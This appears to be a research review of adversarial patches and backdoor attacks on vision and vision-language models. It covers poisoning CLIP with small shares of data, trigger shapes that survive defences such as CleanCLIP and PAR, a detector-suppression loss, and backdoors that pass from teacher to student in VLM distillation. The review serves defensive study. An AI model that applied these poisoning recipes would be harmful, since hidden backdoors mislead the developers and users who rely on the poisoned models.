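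Placing the optimised shape next to the person, where it hides nothing, would help to separate the two explanations. Wang and colleagues did not do this, but in *InfraQR*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) did something similar with infrared images, putting a square patch at the edge of the picture, away from the main object. The patch covered less than 3% of the image and cut the accuracy of OpenAI's CLIP encoder from 98.7% to 0.7%. An earlier patch made of curves, placed at the same spot, lowered accuracy only to 86.9%.

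An attack on a CLIP encoder therefore doesn't need to hide the object. However, the successful patch was a dense grid of nearly black and white cells, inspired by QR codes, and the curves did little. The experiment is evidence against occlusion as a general explanation, but it doesn't show that an outline works without occlusion. The effect was also much smaller on captions, where the dense patch was about as effective as the earlier patches on some VLMs.

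The wrinkles and the X leave most of the object visible, yet accuracy falls sharply, which also suggests that an attack can fool a model without covering the object.

### Is it contrast?

Contrast can't explain the result for YOLOv3, because Wang and colleagues made all the shapes white. In the curved-grid study, a patch resembling a QR code had strong contrast but an attack success rate of at most 22.7%. Contrast still seems to help, since black lines worked best for the curved grid and the filling of the fractal patch mattered more than its curves.

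The wrinkle study has a larger gap, because Hu, Sun and colleagues report no test with the distortion alone or the darkening alone. They describe the brightness change as mild, but their settings multiply the darkest parts of the image by 0.4 to 0.8, which can remove more than half of the light. The large fall in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that bent contours caused it. Small wrinkles generally did more damage than large or medium ones, which fits with a reliance on local shape, but small wrinkles also disturb texture.

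### Is it search effort?

An attacker who tries enough patterns will often find one that works, whatever the patterns look like. The fractal attack can test 20 patterns in each of 150 rounds for a single pair of images. When Chen, Dong and colleagues replaced their search method with a random search, the attack success rate was still 54% to 65%, far higher than with the earlier patches. The curved edges and the original search method each added roughly 5 to 17 percentage points.

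Most of the damage from wrinkles also came from the type of distortion and not from careful optimisation. On OpenCLIP, random wrinkles lowered accuracy by 45 points and evolved ones by 54. The comparison doesn't show whether geometry or brightness caused the drop.

Straightening the lines of the curved grid reduced its ASR on OpenAI's encoder from 94.3% to 7.0%. This looks like the best evidence for shape, but it also removes most of the search space. A 5 × 5 grid has 25 cells to switch on or off and 60 lines to bend, and the straight version can vary only the cells. Its ASR was also lower than the 19.3% that an earlier grid patch reached on the same encoder. The drop is also hard to reconcile with the fractal patch, which kept most of its effect after losing its curves.

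The weak result for freely chosen pixels has a similar problem. A patch has thousands of pixels, and the search had to set them all without gradients, using the same number of queries as for the curved grid. When an attacker has gradients, freely chosen pixels work better. Hu, Han and colleagues compared their X with the same number of pixels placed wherever the gradient was largest. The X made the model predict a chosen wrong class on 83.4% of images, and the freely placed pixels did so on 94.4%.

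They also moved and rotated the X, which made little difference, whereas thicker or denser lines made the attack much stronger. The X worked better than six other shapes with the same number of pixels, but they conclude that its geometry is useful for testing models under a tight restriction and doesn't itself make the attack stronger.

That study also tested whether the same mistake carries through to a VLM. The attack made CLIP choose the intended wrong class on 177 of 214 suitable images. One VLM's captions never mentioned that class, and a second VLM gave an intended wrong answer on only 9 images. The VLMs' answers got worse, but they did not simply repeat the encoder's error. The researchers seem to have built the attack on a different encoder from those in the two VLMs, which may explain part of the gap.

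### The missing test of shape bias

None of these studies measured how strongly its models prefer or recognise shapes, so none can show that shape bias makes a model easier to attack. The closest comparison is between ordinary and infrared images. The fractal patch had a higher ASR on infrared images than on ordinary ones for all four encoders, for example 84.5% against 69.5% for OpenAI CLIP. That fits the idea that contours matter more when there is little texture. But the infrared images were synthetic, the encoders had extra training to process them, and the patch was filled differently in each version.

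The encoders' ranking also changes with the attack. OpenAI's encoder was by far the most vulnerable to the curved grid but, by a small margin, the least vulnerable to the fractal patch. A fixed preference for shape would not easily explain this reversal, although the two attacks differ in other ways, including whether one patch has to work on every image.

Chengyin Hu is an author of all five studies of VLMs and their encoders, so they are not independent either. The strongest evidence that a plain outline can fool a model remains Wang and colleagues' work on classifiers and detectors. A direct test on VLMs would use the same white shapes, place some away from the object, and compare models whose sensitivity to shape is already known.

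## Why do stripes and triangles survive the cleaning of a poisoned model?

Stripes and triangles probably survive because the usual cleaning method doesn't train the model to ignore anything like them. Singh, Croce and Hein (2024) proposed this explanation in *Perturb and Recover* after planting geometric triggers in CLIP and trying to remove them. Their experiments support it only in part. They didn't measure shape bias, so it remains unknown whether a preference for shape helps such triggers survive.

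### How a backdoor gets into CLIP

CLIP is vulnerable to poisoning because it learns from hundreds of millions of image-text pairs collected from the web, where anyone can publish, and nobody can check that many pairs by hand. Singh and colleagues cite researchers who cheaply gained control of part of two such datasets, LAION-400M and COYO-700M.

An attacker also needs very few poisoned pairs. *CleanCLIP* (Bansal, Singhi and colleagues, 2023) trained CLIP models from scratch on 3 million pairs, adding a small patch of noise to some of the images and replacing their captions with ones such as "a photo of a banana". With 75 poisoned pairs, or 0.0025% of the data, the attack success rate (ASR) was 95.3%.

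CLIP's training pulls each image's vector towards that of its caption, so the model learns to link the trigger to "banana". Bansal and colleagues measured the effect as the distance 2 − 2cos(v, v′) between the vectors of a photograph and a copy carrying a trigger. The average distance was 0.4 in an unpoisoned model (a cosine of 0.8) and 1.62 in the poisoned model (a cosine of 0.19), so the trigger outweighed most of what the two pictures shared.

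### Cleaning by further training

Training a new CLIP model is expensive, so defenders usually fine-tune the poisoned one, which means training it further on a much smaller set of trusted pairs. Singh and colleagues used 250,000 pairs, 1/1,600 of the number that OpenAI used to train CLIP. Defenders don't know what the trigger looks like.

Ordinary CLIP training on clean pairs barely helps. In Bansal and colleagues' tests, it lowered the ASR of a noise patch from 99.9% to 99.8%. The clean images don't contain the trigger, so nothing in them contradicts the link between the trigger and the word. CleanCLIP, their cleaning method, therefore adds a second part to the loss:

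L = λ₁ · L_CLIP + λ₂ · L_SS

L_CLIP is the ordinary loss, which keeps images close to their captions. For L_SS, the defender makes an altered copy (an augmentation) of every image and every caption. The image half of L_SS is

−(1/2N) Σⱼ log [ exp(s · cos(vⱼ, ṽⱼ)) / Σₖ exp(s · cos(vⱼ, ṽₖ)) ]

Here vⱼ is the vector of image j, ṽⱼ is the vector of its altered copy, N is the number of images in the batch and s is a scaling factor. The fraction has the same form as CLIP's classification formula, with altered images in place of sentences. The loss falls when an image is closer to its own altered copy than to the copies of other images. The other half does the same for captions, which the defender alters by swapping in synonyms, for example.

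L_SS never compares an image with a text, so it can reorganise the image vectors without reinforcing the link between the trigger and "banana". Used alone, it cut the ASR of the noise patch to 0.9%, but clean accuracy on ImageNet fell from 19.1% to 13.1%. With both parts of the loss, the ASR was 10.5% and clean accuracy 18.1%. Clean accuracy is low throughout because the models were trained on only 3 million pairs. When Bansal and colleagues planted a noise patch in OpenAI's much stronger CLIP, CleanCLIP reduced the ASR from 94.6% to 17%, and clean accuracy fell from 58.4% to 57%.

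The alterations determine what the model learns to ignore. If the copies differ from the originals in colour, for example, the model can lower the loss by relying less on colour. CleanCLIP takes its image alterations from AutoAugment, a collection of operations such as rotation, colour inversion and contrast changes.

### Replacing noise with regular forms

Singh and colleagues planted their backdoors by training OpenAI's CLIP further on 400,000 pairs, 2,000 of which were poisoned. They used two established types of trigger. One is a small patch at a random position. The other is an overlay, which blends a pattern N into the whole image I:

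altered image = (1 − n) · I + n · N

The number n sets the strength of the pattern. Both types normally use random noise, but the researchers used regular forms instead. They filled the patch with coloured stripes one pixel wide. For the overlay, they used similar stripes, faint triangles with 14-pixel sides, or the word "Watermarked" in red.

The striped overlay was much fainter than the noise overlay, with n = 0.03 instead of 0.2. On the 255-step pixel scale, it changes a value by at most about 8 steps, which is the common limit for adversarial perturbations. The noise overlay can change a value by up to 51 steps.

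They also tested RoCLIP, a defence introduced in *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2023). RoCLIP protects a model during training on data that may be poisoned. Every few epochs, it replaces each image's caption with the one most similar to the image in a large random pool. Early in training, a photograph of a dog with a trigger is closer to captions about dogs than to captions about bananas, so the model trains less on the poisoned pair.

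The table shows the ASR on ImageNet images, in percent, for two CLIP models with different image encoders.

| Trigger | ResNet-50, poisoned | ResNet-50, after RoCLIP | ResNet-50, after CleanCLIP | ViT-B/32, poisoned | ViT-B/32, after CleanCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise patch | 99.2 | 75.1 | 14.5 | 89.9 | 6.4 |
| Striped patch | 99.8 | 82.0 | 62.3 | 99.1 | 86.8 |
| Noise overlay | 99.4 | 1.5 | 19.5 | 50.9 | 0.1 |
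| Striped overlay | 95.6 | 7.0 | 61.8 | 99.8 | 15.2 |
| Triangle overlay | 85.7 | 37.1 | 48.7 | 99.7 | 91.4 |
| Text overlay | 95.6 | 59.1 | 42.4 | 99.8 | 62.9 |

CleanCLIP removed most of the effect of the noise triggers from both encoders but left every regular trigger with a higher attack success rate than its noise counterpart. The gap varied a lot. The striped overlay largely survived on ResNet-50 but not on the vision transformer ViT-B/32, where the triangles were the most persistent trigger.

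How well the attack survives cleaning also depends on the target word. After CleanCLIP on ResNet-50, the striped patch had an ASR of 62.3% when the target was "banana", 37.7% for "refrigerator" and 72.9% for "strawberry".

RoCLIP, by contrast, failed against the noise patch but nearly eliminated the striped overlay, so a trigger's regularity doesn't explain where RoCLIP fails. Patches may be harder to remove than overlays. With only 10,000 clean pairs, Bansal and colleagues found that CleanCLIP also left a higher ASR for a noise patch (53.0%) than for a noise overlay (5.9%). Singh and colleagues' setup was also a difficult test for RoCLIP, because they started from a pretrained model and kept the poisoned pairs in the training data. RoCLIP's clean accuracy was also about 5 points lower than CleanCLIP's.

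### Do the augmentations resemble noise?

Singh and colleagues think CleanCLIP works against noise triggers "most likely" because its augmentations include random noise, so the model learns to ignore noise. Stripes, triangles and lettering remain after the augmentations, so the model doesn't learn to ignore them.

To test this, they added stripes to CleanCLIP's augmentations and repeated the cleaning on ResNet-50. The striped overlay's ASR fell from 61.8% to 0.1%, but the text overlay's fell only from 42.4% to 34.6%. Clean accuracy hardly changed. A defender who guesses the trigger can therefore remove it, but augmenting with one regular pattern gives little protection against another. They didn't report the same test for the striped patch or the triangles.

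AutoAugment doesn't add noise, which is a problem for the first half of the explanation. *AutoAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2018) lists 16 operations that shift, tilt or rotate the image, change its colours or sharpness, blank out a square or blend in another picture. Bansal and colleagues used the version in the software library PyTorch, whose *Source code for torchvision.transforms.autoaugment* contains no noise operation either. RoCLIP's augmentations are cropping, flipping, colour changes, greyscale and blur.

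A modified version of the explanation could still be right. A model can recognize a fixed patch of noise only by its exact arrangement of pixels, and rotating or tilting the image disturbs that arrangement, whereas stripes remain recognizable as stripes. Training on rotated or tilted images could therefore make a model less sensitive to exact arrangements without making it less sensitive to stripes. Nobody has tested this.

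The appendix of *Perturb and Recover* instead concludes that CleanCLIP removes a backdoor only by moving the model's parameters far from their poisoned values, not through its augmentation loss, and that this movement also damages the model's normal abilities. When Singh and colleagues raised the weight of the augmentation loss as high as 1,000, the ASR of the striped patch stayed roughly constant. Making each training step 1.5 times as large cut the ASR from 62.3% to 16.8%, but clean accuracy also fell from 53.0% to 49.8%.

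That conclusion is too broad, because adding stripes to the augmentations, with no other change, eliminated the striped overlay attack. Bansal and colleagues also found that the attack success rate of a noise overlay fell steadily as they raised the weight of the augmentation loss from 0.5 to 8. The loss seems to clean a model when the augmentations suit the trigger, and to do little otherwise.

Some later defences reconstruct the trigger from the poisoned model instead of guessing it. For each class, *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) searches for a perturbation that makes the model choose that class, then picks out the class with the most suspicious result. Fine-tuning the model on images with that class's perturbation and their correct labels brought the attack success rate below 10%. *InverTune* (2025) also reconstructs the trigger, then uses it to find the parts of the model that respond to it.

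### Moving the model away from its poisoned state

Singh and colleagues' own defence, PAR (short for Perturb and Recover), doesn't depend on a guess about the trigger. It keeps a frozen copy of the poisoned model and pushes the vectors of the model in training away from those of the copy. For images, the distance between the two models is

S = average of ‖v − v_P‖² = 2 − 2 · average of cos(v, v_P)

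where v is an image's current vector and v_P is its vector in the poisoned copy. PAR calculates the same distance for captions and minimises

L = L_CLIP − ½ (S_image + S_text)

Once a distance passes a threshold τ, it stops counting. Only the ordinary CLIP loss then remains, and the model recovers its normal performance. The researchers set τ to 2.15, which corresponds to an average cosine of −0.075, so a typical image's new vector is at slightly more than a right angle to its old one. The model can still work after such a large change because CLIP depends on images matching their captions, wherever both lie.

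The formula doesn't guarantee that the backdoor disappears. Rotating the vectors of both encoders in the same way would satisfy it but leave every similarity between images and texts unchanged, including the similarity between triggered images and "banana". The case for PAR is therefore experimental. The table shows the ASR (in percent) on ImageNet after cleaning with PAR.

| Trigger | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
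|---|---|---|
| Noise patch | 6.3 | 0.1 |
| Striped patch | 42.4 | 50.1 |
| Noise overlay | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Striped overlay | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Triangle overlay | 10.3 | 15.9 |
| Text overlay | 18.1 | 37.3 |

PAR did better than CleanCLIP against all six triggers on both encoders, with similar clean accuracy. The comparison is reasonably fair, because the researchers tuned CleanCLIP on the striped patch and then chose τ so that PAR had the same clean accuracy there. But part of PAR's advantage comes from its training schedule. When PAR used CleanCLIP's schedule, its ASR rose from 0.1% to 25.4% for the striped overlay on ResNet-50, and from 42.4% to 51.5% for the striped patch.

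Even with PAR, the striped patch kept close to half its effect. Removing more of that effect lowers accuracy. On ViT-B/32, Singh and colleagues replaced the 250,000 real pairs with 500,000 pairs of AI-generated images and captions, which lowered the striped patch's ASR from 50.1% to 3.7% and clean accuracy from 54.4% to 48.0%. On the larger ViT-L/14, PAR reduced the striped patch's ASR to 0.0%, compared with 84.5% for CleanCLIP. Clean accuracy, which was 73.5% before cleaning, was 65.8% with PAR and 68.7% with CleanCLIP.

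A trigger that seems nearly gone on one task can also remain effective on another. Singh and colleagues tested the models on retrieving captions for COCO photographs and counted an attack as successful if the target was among the top five captions. On ViT-B/32, the triangle overlay still succeeded on 91.5% of images after PAR, although its ASR in classification was only 15.9%.

PAR also uses augmentations, which complicate the original explanation. During cleaning, it adds random noise to about half the images and blanks out a tiny area in about half. Against the striped overlay on ResNet-50, PAR left an ASR of 18.7% when it only blanked out areas and 0.2% when it only added noise. Noise doesn't look like stripes, so an augmentation can help remove a trigger that it doesn't resemble. Training with noise may make a model less sensitive to any faint, fine pattern. That would fit with the striped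 patch surviving, since its stripes have full contrast.

These results lack independent confirmation. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) compares CleanCLIP and PAR with a defence that finds and repaints suspicious areas of each incoming image. It reports an ASR of 62.3% after CleanCLIP and 42.4% after PAR for a physical trigger on ImageNet. *Perturb and Recover* gives exactly the same figures for the striped patch on ResNet-50, although the 2026 study used a different trigger and encoder, so the comparison shouldn't count as a replication.

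It is also unclear what happens when a poisoned CLIP encoder becomes part of a VLM that writes answers. Singh and colleagues argue that the backdoor needs the text encoder to work, so it doesn't simply carry over to models such as LLaVA, which use only the image encoder. They report no experiment on this. Bansal and colleagues' distances show that poisoning changes the image encoder itself and causes pictures with the trigger to cluster together. A VLM built on that encoder might therefore misread those pictures, whether or not it answered "banana".

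### Is shape bias involved?

*Perturb and Recover* doesn't report the shape bias of any model, so it offers only indirect hints. The best one is that, after CleanCLIP, the striped patch, the triangles and the text survived better on ViT-B/32 than on ResNet-50, while both noise triggers survived less well. A preference for shape could explain these differences, since CLIP's large vision transformers had a much higher shape bias than its ResNet-50 in Gavrikov and colleagues' tests.

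The striped overlay showed the opposite pattern, however, and the encoders differ in many ways besides shape bias. ViT-B/32 had also learned the noise overlay poorly, with an ASR of only 50.9% before cleaning.

It isn't clear that these triggers are shapes in the sense meant by "shape bias". Fine stripes that fill an area are closer to a texture than to an object's outline. The striped patch is 16 × 16 pixels, smaller than one of the 32 × 32 squares into which ViT-B/32 cuts an image, so a model can detect it without following a contour across the picture. A texture-biased model might learn such a trigger as easily as a shape-biased one. CLIP can also read words in images, so it may treat the "Watermarked" text overlay as a word as well as a pattern.

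The noise and stripe triggers differ in colour as well as regularity. The stripes have fully saturated colours, which could make them harder to remove whatever their arrangement. A better control would be the striped patch with its pixels shuffled, which would keep the same colours and contrast but have no lines.

To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to vary the augmentations and the model's use of shape independently. They could take several CLIP models with the same architecture but different measured sensitivity to shape, and plant the striped patch, the shuffled patch and a single large outline in each. They would then clean every model three times: with the standard augmentations, with noise added and with stripes added. They would need several target words and repeated runs, because the results varied so much between "refrigerator" and "strawberry".

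If a mismatch between trigger and augmentation is the cause, each trigger's survival should depend on the augmentations and vary little between models. If shape bias contributes, the large outline should survive better in models that are more sensitive to shape, even with the same augmentations, while the shuffled patch should not. The striped patch would show whether models treat fine stripes as a shape or as a texture. The models would also need to have similar ASRs before cleaning, since a trigger could otherwise seem to survive better only because the model had learned it better.

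## Which property of a backdoor trigger does a model learn?

Models seem to learn whatever stays the same across the poisoned examples, as long as they can detect it. If a trigger always sits in one corner during training, its position becomes part of the trigger. If it moves around, the model learns to recognise it anywhere. Experiments support this for position, size, colour and texture, but there is very little evidence for shape, because the main experiments don't change a trigger's outline while keeping everything else fixed.

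### Position, size and colour

The simplest experiment is to train a classifier on one version of a trigger and test it on another. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, did this with two CNNs, VGG-19 and ResNet-34, trained on small photographs from CIFAR-10. Their trigger was a 3 × 3 black and grey square in one corner. The attack success rate (ASR) was 100% when the square stayed in its training position, but below 50% when it moved by two or three pixels.

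Darkening the grey pixels also lowered the ASR sharply, while lightening them made little difference. The networks may therefore have learned to respond to something like a minimum brightness in that place rather than an exact shade. Li and colleagues define a trigger's appearance as its colours and the arrangement of its pixels, which would include its shape, but they changed only the colours.

They then randomly flipped, shrank and padded the poisoned images during training, so that the square no longer had a fixed place or size. Before this change, shrinking the test images by four pixels and padding them had cut the ASR on VGG-19 from 100% to 1.6%. Afterwards, the ASR stayed at 100%. They also printed a few attacked images and photographed them from different distances, and only the model trained this way still gave the attacker's label.

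Object detectors show a similar effect for size. *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) studied backdoors that make a detector overlook any object carrying the trigger. An older attack that used triggers of one size in training hid 33% of the triggered objects in COCO photographs from the detector FCOS, 38% from Faster R-CNN and 32% from DINO. With triggers of random sizes, the same attack hid 55%, 62% and 80%.

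Their own attack hid 97% to 98% on all three detectors. It assumes that the attacker controls the training process, and it adds a penalty to the detector's training objective for every predicted box that overlaps a triggered object:

penalty = −log[1 − σ(z − τ)]

z is the detector's score for the object's true class, τ is a threshold, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The penalty grows as the detector becomes more confident, from 0.69 when σ is 0.5 to 4.6 when σ is 0.99. The detector therefore learns to suppress the true class whenever the trigger is present. Dunnett and colleagues report that the resulting backdoor works at different positions and sizes.

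They also show that a detector can have a high attack success rate (ASR) without having learned to replace the true class with the attacker's. An earlier attack made FCOS detect the attacker's chosen class on 99.5% of triggered objects, but FCOS still detected the true class on 75.9% of them. It had often learned to add a second label, perhaps because it treated the trigger as a separate object.

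*Color Matters* (Herath, Zhao and Bagchi, 2026) is the clearest study of colour. The study used federated learning, in which many participants train copies of a model on their own data and a server combines the results. Two of the ten participants were malicious. The model, a ResNet-18 classifier, sorted portraits by hair colour, and the triggers were black or white masks and sunglasses that an image editor added to the photographs. The table gives the ASR in percent for a plain attack and for a stronger attack against a server with a defence.

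| Trigger and target class | Plain, matching colour | Plain, other colour | Defended, matching colour | Defended, other colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask, "blond" | 91.7 | 84.7 | 86.1 | 71.8 |
| Mask, "black" | 99.9 | 91.3 | 99.8 | 95.5 |
| Sunglasses, "blond" | 94.1 | 87.9 | 96.9 | 90.1 |
| Sunglasses, "black" | 96.6 | 93.0 | 97.7 | 94.9 |

White counts as the match for blond hair, and black for black hair. The matching colour did better in all eight comparisons. Herath and colleagues report a gain of about 3 to 7 points, although the gaps in their results range from 2.8 to 14.3 points. The largest gap is the least certain, because the black mask's attack success rate in that setting had a standard deviation of 35 points across runs.

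Matching the colour helped, but the backdoor also worked fairly well without a match. The experiment doesn't show whether a model trained on a black mask would respond to a white one, because each model's training and test masks were the same colour. A hair-colour classifier also has to distinguish light from dark, so colour may matter less when the classes differ in shape. Part of the gap could exist before any poisoning, if a white mask already makes a clean model slightly more likely to predict "blond".

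*SoK* (Abad, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023) is the largest of the four studies, with 11,120 backdoored classifiers. It adapted pretrained versions of four CNNs (AlexNet, VGG, ResNet and GoogLeNet) to new tasks. For patch triggers, it combined three sizes, five positions and three colours with four poisoning rates, but didn't vary shape. Trigger size influenced the attack success rate more than the poisoning rate did, and AlexNet was more resistant to the attacks than the other networks.

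### Why the studies disagree

A shift of three pixels broke the backdoor in the 2021 classifiers, yet the 2026 detectors responded to a trigger at different positions. Training probably explains most of this difference. Li and colleagues at first kept the trigger in one place, so the networks never saw it elsewhere during training. When they varied the trigger during training, the weakness disappeared.

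Image size also matters. A three-pixel shift covers about 9% of the width of a 32-pixel CIFAR-10 image, equivalent to a 60-pixel shift in a photograph 640 pixels wide. Detectors must also find ordinary objects anywhere in a scene, so they may learn a trigger that changes position more readily than a classifier that gives one label to the whole picture.

Li and colleagues changed a trigger after training to see which versions the model would still recognise, while Herath and colleagues compared how well models learned different triggers. These experiments test different things, since a property can matter a great deal for learning a trigger but little for recognising it afterwards, or the other way round.

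### Texture and high frequencies

Many triggers leave traces in an image's fine detail even when people can hardly see them. Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, found these traces with the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses. It rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns. For a single row of N pixels with values xₙ, the strength of wave k is

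Xₖ = Σₙ xₙ cos[π(n + ½)k / N], with n from 0 to N − 1

Small values of k describe gradual changes across the row, and large values describe rapid ones. In natural photographs, the strength of a wave is roughly inversely proportional to the square of its frequency, so a wave with ten times the frequency has about a hundredth of the strength. Even a weak trigger can therefore stand out among the high frequencies.

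Zeng and colleagues examined eight triggers, including white squares, a watermark, a blended cartoon picture, faint perturbations and facial features made by an image generator. All of them added strong high frequencies. Small patches do this because they have abrupt edges, and blending two unrelated pictures does it because neighbouring pixels then differ more than usual. Image generators do it because they enlarge small internal grids into full pictures, which leaves artefacts.

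These traces make triggers easy to find. One detector learned from the frequency patterns of clean images and of copies with generic changes, such as random blocks, noise and shadows. It caught 98.5% of images with triggers on average, though its training included none of those triggers. On CIFAR-10 it caught 90.5% of the white squares, while the same approach applied to raw pixels caught 1.4%.

The detector was less reliable on a new kind of image. When the researchers trained it on CIFAR-10 and tested it on traffic signs, it still caught at least 96% of the triggers, but its overall accuracy was only about 68%. Half of the test images were clean, so it must have wrongly flagged more than 60% of the clean ones.

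High-frequency traces in an image don't prove that the model uses them. Filtering the high frequencies out of existing triggers made them less effective, but Zeng and colleagues could design smooth triggers that worked. The uniform colour shift in *Color Backdoor* is also an effective trigger, though it changes only the average level, X₀, and so adds no high frequencies apart from any caused by clipping at the ends of the pixel scale. *Poison Ink* hides its signal along existing edges, which already contain high frequencies, so it may also be harder to detect from high-frequency traces.

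### A texture that passes from teacher to student

Texture triggers can also spread from one VLM to another. Developers often train a smaller student model to imitate a larger teacher model. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answer, and the teacher provides the probability it would have given each possible next word. The student then adjusts its probabilities towards the teacher's. This looks fairly safe because the student never reads an answer written by the teacher.

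Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing*, tested it on LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL2.5. They planted a backdoor in the teacher that made it refuse to answer whenever an image contained the trigger. In most tests, the trigger was a textured patch in the corner of the image, and some of the student's training images also contained it.

When a Qwen2.5-VL model with 7 billion parameters taught one with 3 billion, the student picked up the backdoor abruptly as the share of its training images with the trigger rose. Its ASR was zero up to 7.5%, 72.8% at 10%, and 98.6% at 12.5%. Students still learned the backdoor when the researchers removed every refusal from their training answers, so the teacher's probabilities were enough to pass it on.

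Their analysis explains the sudden jump. Let p be the student's probability of starting a refusal, z the log-odds of p, and h the log-odds that the teacher's probabilities pull it towards. The pull on z in a training step is proportional to

p(1 − p)(h − z)

The factor p(1 − p) is about 0.001 when p is 0.001, and 250 times larger, 0.25, when p is 0.5. A student that almost never refuses therefore learns very slowly at first, then much faster once refusals become a little more likely. The student also begins to write more refusals, so it gets more of the teacher's guidance on how to continue them.

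In another test, the attacker controlled only the teacher, and the student trained on clean images. The trigger was a fixed random texture blended over the whole image at 5% strength, which changes each pixel value by at most about 13 out of 255. The researchers trained the teacher to keep answering normally on images with the texture, but to give refusal words a higher probability than usual. The 3-billion-parameter student then refused on 73.0% of images with the texture and 5.0% of clean images, though the rate on clean images varied widely between runs.

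Fu and colleagues suggest that ordinary photographs contain enough fine texture to weakly trigger the teacher's hidden tendency, and that the student gradually learns it. They support this with research on texture bias, including the study by Geirhos and colleagues, but acknowledge that the mechanism remains unclear. The result doesn't show that texture transfers better than shape, because photographs also contain many edges and outlines, and a faint outline covering the whole picture might work the same way.

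The training changed only the language model, not the vision encoder or connector. The encoder's vectors must therefore already have contained information about a faint texture, which fits Gavrikov and colleagues' conclusion that these vectors contain both shape and texture.

### How strong does a trigger have to be?

An attacker can usually compensate for fewer poisoned examples with a stronger trigger. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, calculated how much stronger it must be. They analysed a single artificial neuron that separates two classes:

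f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c

The first term weights each input value separately. In the second term, u describes one pattern, the neuron's feature, and β sets how strongly the neuron reacts to the square of that pattern's strength. The attacker takes a share π of one class, adds a trigger of strength α to each example, and relabels it as the other class.

If the neuron has only the first term, the poisoned examples tilt w towards the trigger by an amount proportional to πα. When a test image contains the trigger at strength α, the total push towards the wrong class is therefore proportional to πα × α = πα².

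If u lines up with the trigger, the second term adds a much larger push. Training makes β proportional to πα², and the neuron's response to the trigger in a test image is proportional to α². Multiplying them gives πα⁴. To keep the push constant as π shrinks, the attacker needs

α ∝ π^(−1/2) without such a feature, and α ∝ π^(−1/4) with one

If the attacker can poison only one sixteenth as much data, α² must grow 16-fold without the feature, so the trigger must be four times as strong. With the feature, α⁴ must grow 16-fold, so the trigger only needs to be twice as strong. A pattern that had changed pixel values by 8 steps would need to change them by 32 steps without the feature and 16 with it.

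The feature doesn't have to exist before the attack, because in the main version of the theory, training adapts u to the poisoned data. The same flexibility that lets networks learn useful features therefore also makes them easier to attack. This adaptation doesn't make the attack perfect, because the ASR has the same upper limit with or without it as π approaches zero. If the neuron's clean accuracy is 93%, that limit is about 98.5%.

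Seddik and Seddik tested the formulas on artificial data with the same averages and spread as pairs of classes, such as the handwritten digits 3 and 8, from three image collections. The results followed both laws closely. When 1% of one digit class was poisoned, the ASR was 97% with the feature and 15% without it at the same trigger strength. Small neural networks that could adapt their features also needed weaker triggers than networks that couldn't. None of the tests used a VLM.

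The theory partly explains an earlier finding that attackers need a nearly constant number of poisoned documents to backdoor language models of very different sizes. As the clean data grows, a constant number becomes a smaller share, so the theory predicts that the trigger must become stronger, but only slowly. In the language model experiments, however, the attack did not become harder.

### What this would predict for shape

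The theory doesn't cover shape, so applying it to shape bias is an inference. A shape-biased model presumably has some features that respond to outlines. An outline trigger would overlap with those features, so the quarter-power law might apply. In a texture-biased model, the half-power law could apply to the same trigger. If so, an attacker with one sixteenth of the poisoned data would have to double the outline's contrast in the shape-biased model and quadruple it in the texture-biased one.

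The overlap wouldn't have to be large. For a feature that only partly matches the trigger, the theory predicts a switch between the two laws at about π^(1/4) of the greatest possible overlap, where π is the poisoned share. This fraction is 0.32 when the poisoned share is 1% and 0.10 when it is 0.01%, so weak matches matter more as the poison gets rarer.

Any advantage of outline triggers over texture triggers should be clearest when training can hardly change the model's features, as in a VLM with a frozen vision encoder. A network that can change its features would adapt to either trigger whatever its original bias, so the difference might disappear.

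Shape bias could also make an outline harder to use as a trigger. If outlines vary widely in the clean data, the trigger has to stand out from that variation. Seddik and Seddik's formula implies that a trigger needs more strength along a direction in which the data already vary widely, although they write the opposite. The required strength is proportional to 1/T, where T is the size of the trigger relative to the ordinary variation, so it rises as that variation grows.

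An outline that resembles the target class would cause a different problem. The theory shows that a trigger pointing towards the target class shifts even a clean model's answers, as the white mask may do for "blond". In a shape-biased model, a banana-shaped trigger with the target "banana" might therefore work partly as an adversarial example. A fair test would need an outline unrelated to the target and a measurement of the trigger's effect on the unpoisoned model.

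### Words and pictures as triggers in VLMs

In a VLM, the attacker can also put the trigger in the question, which is often more effective than an image trigger. *BackdoorVLM* compared text triggers, image triggers and combinations of the two on LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Its main tests kept the vision encoder fixed and trained the language model and connector on the poisoned data.

The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) in percent on LLaVA at two poisoning rates. In the false-image task, the backdoored model describes the Mona Lisa regardless of what the picture shows.

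| Image trigger | Refusal, 1% | Refusal, 5% | False image, 1% | False image, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch of noise, random position | 0.0 | 99.0 | 0.6 | 65.4 |
| Wavy stripes over the whole image | 0.0 | 98.8 | 8.6 | 92.3 |
| Cartoon picture blended over the whole image | 97.3 | 99.4 | 93.8 | 98.1 |

An unusual word in the question reached 100% and 98.4% on the two tasks at the 1% rate. One likely reason is that the word goes straight to the language model, while an image trigger passes through an encoder that never trained on it.

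The differences between the image triggers almost vanish on the refusal task at 5%, so the 1% results at least partly measure how quickly a model learns each trigger, not whether it can. The researchers attribute the success of the blended cartoon to its large area. Maps of the encoder's attention partly support this. Attention was concentrated on the patch but spread out for the cartoon, so the model may need to detect only part of the cartoon. Area can't be the whole explanation, because the stripes also covered the entire image and failed at 1%. In CLIP, however, stripes were among the triggers that best survived cleaning, although those stripes were much finer.

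The cartoon differs from the noise and the stripes in colour, content and strength as well as in having recognisable outlines, so its success may not be due to shape. A scrambled version of the cartoon, with the same colours and area but no outlines, would separate these explanations.

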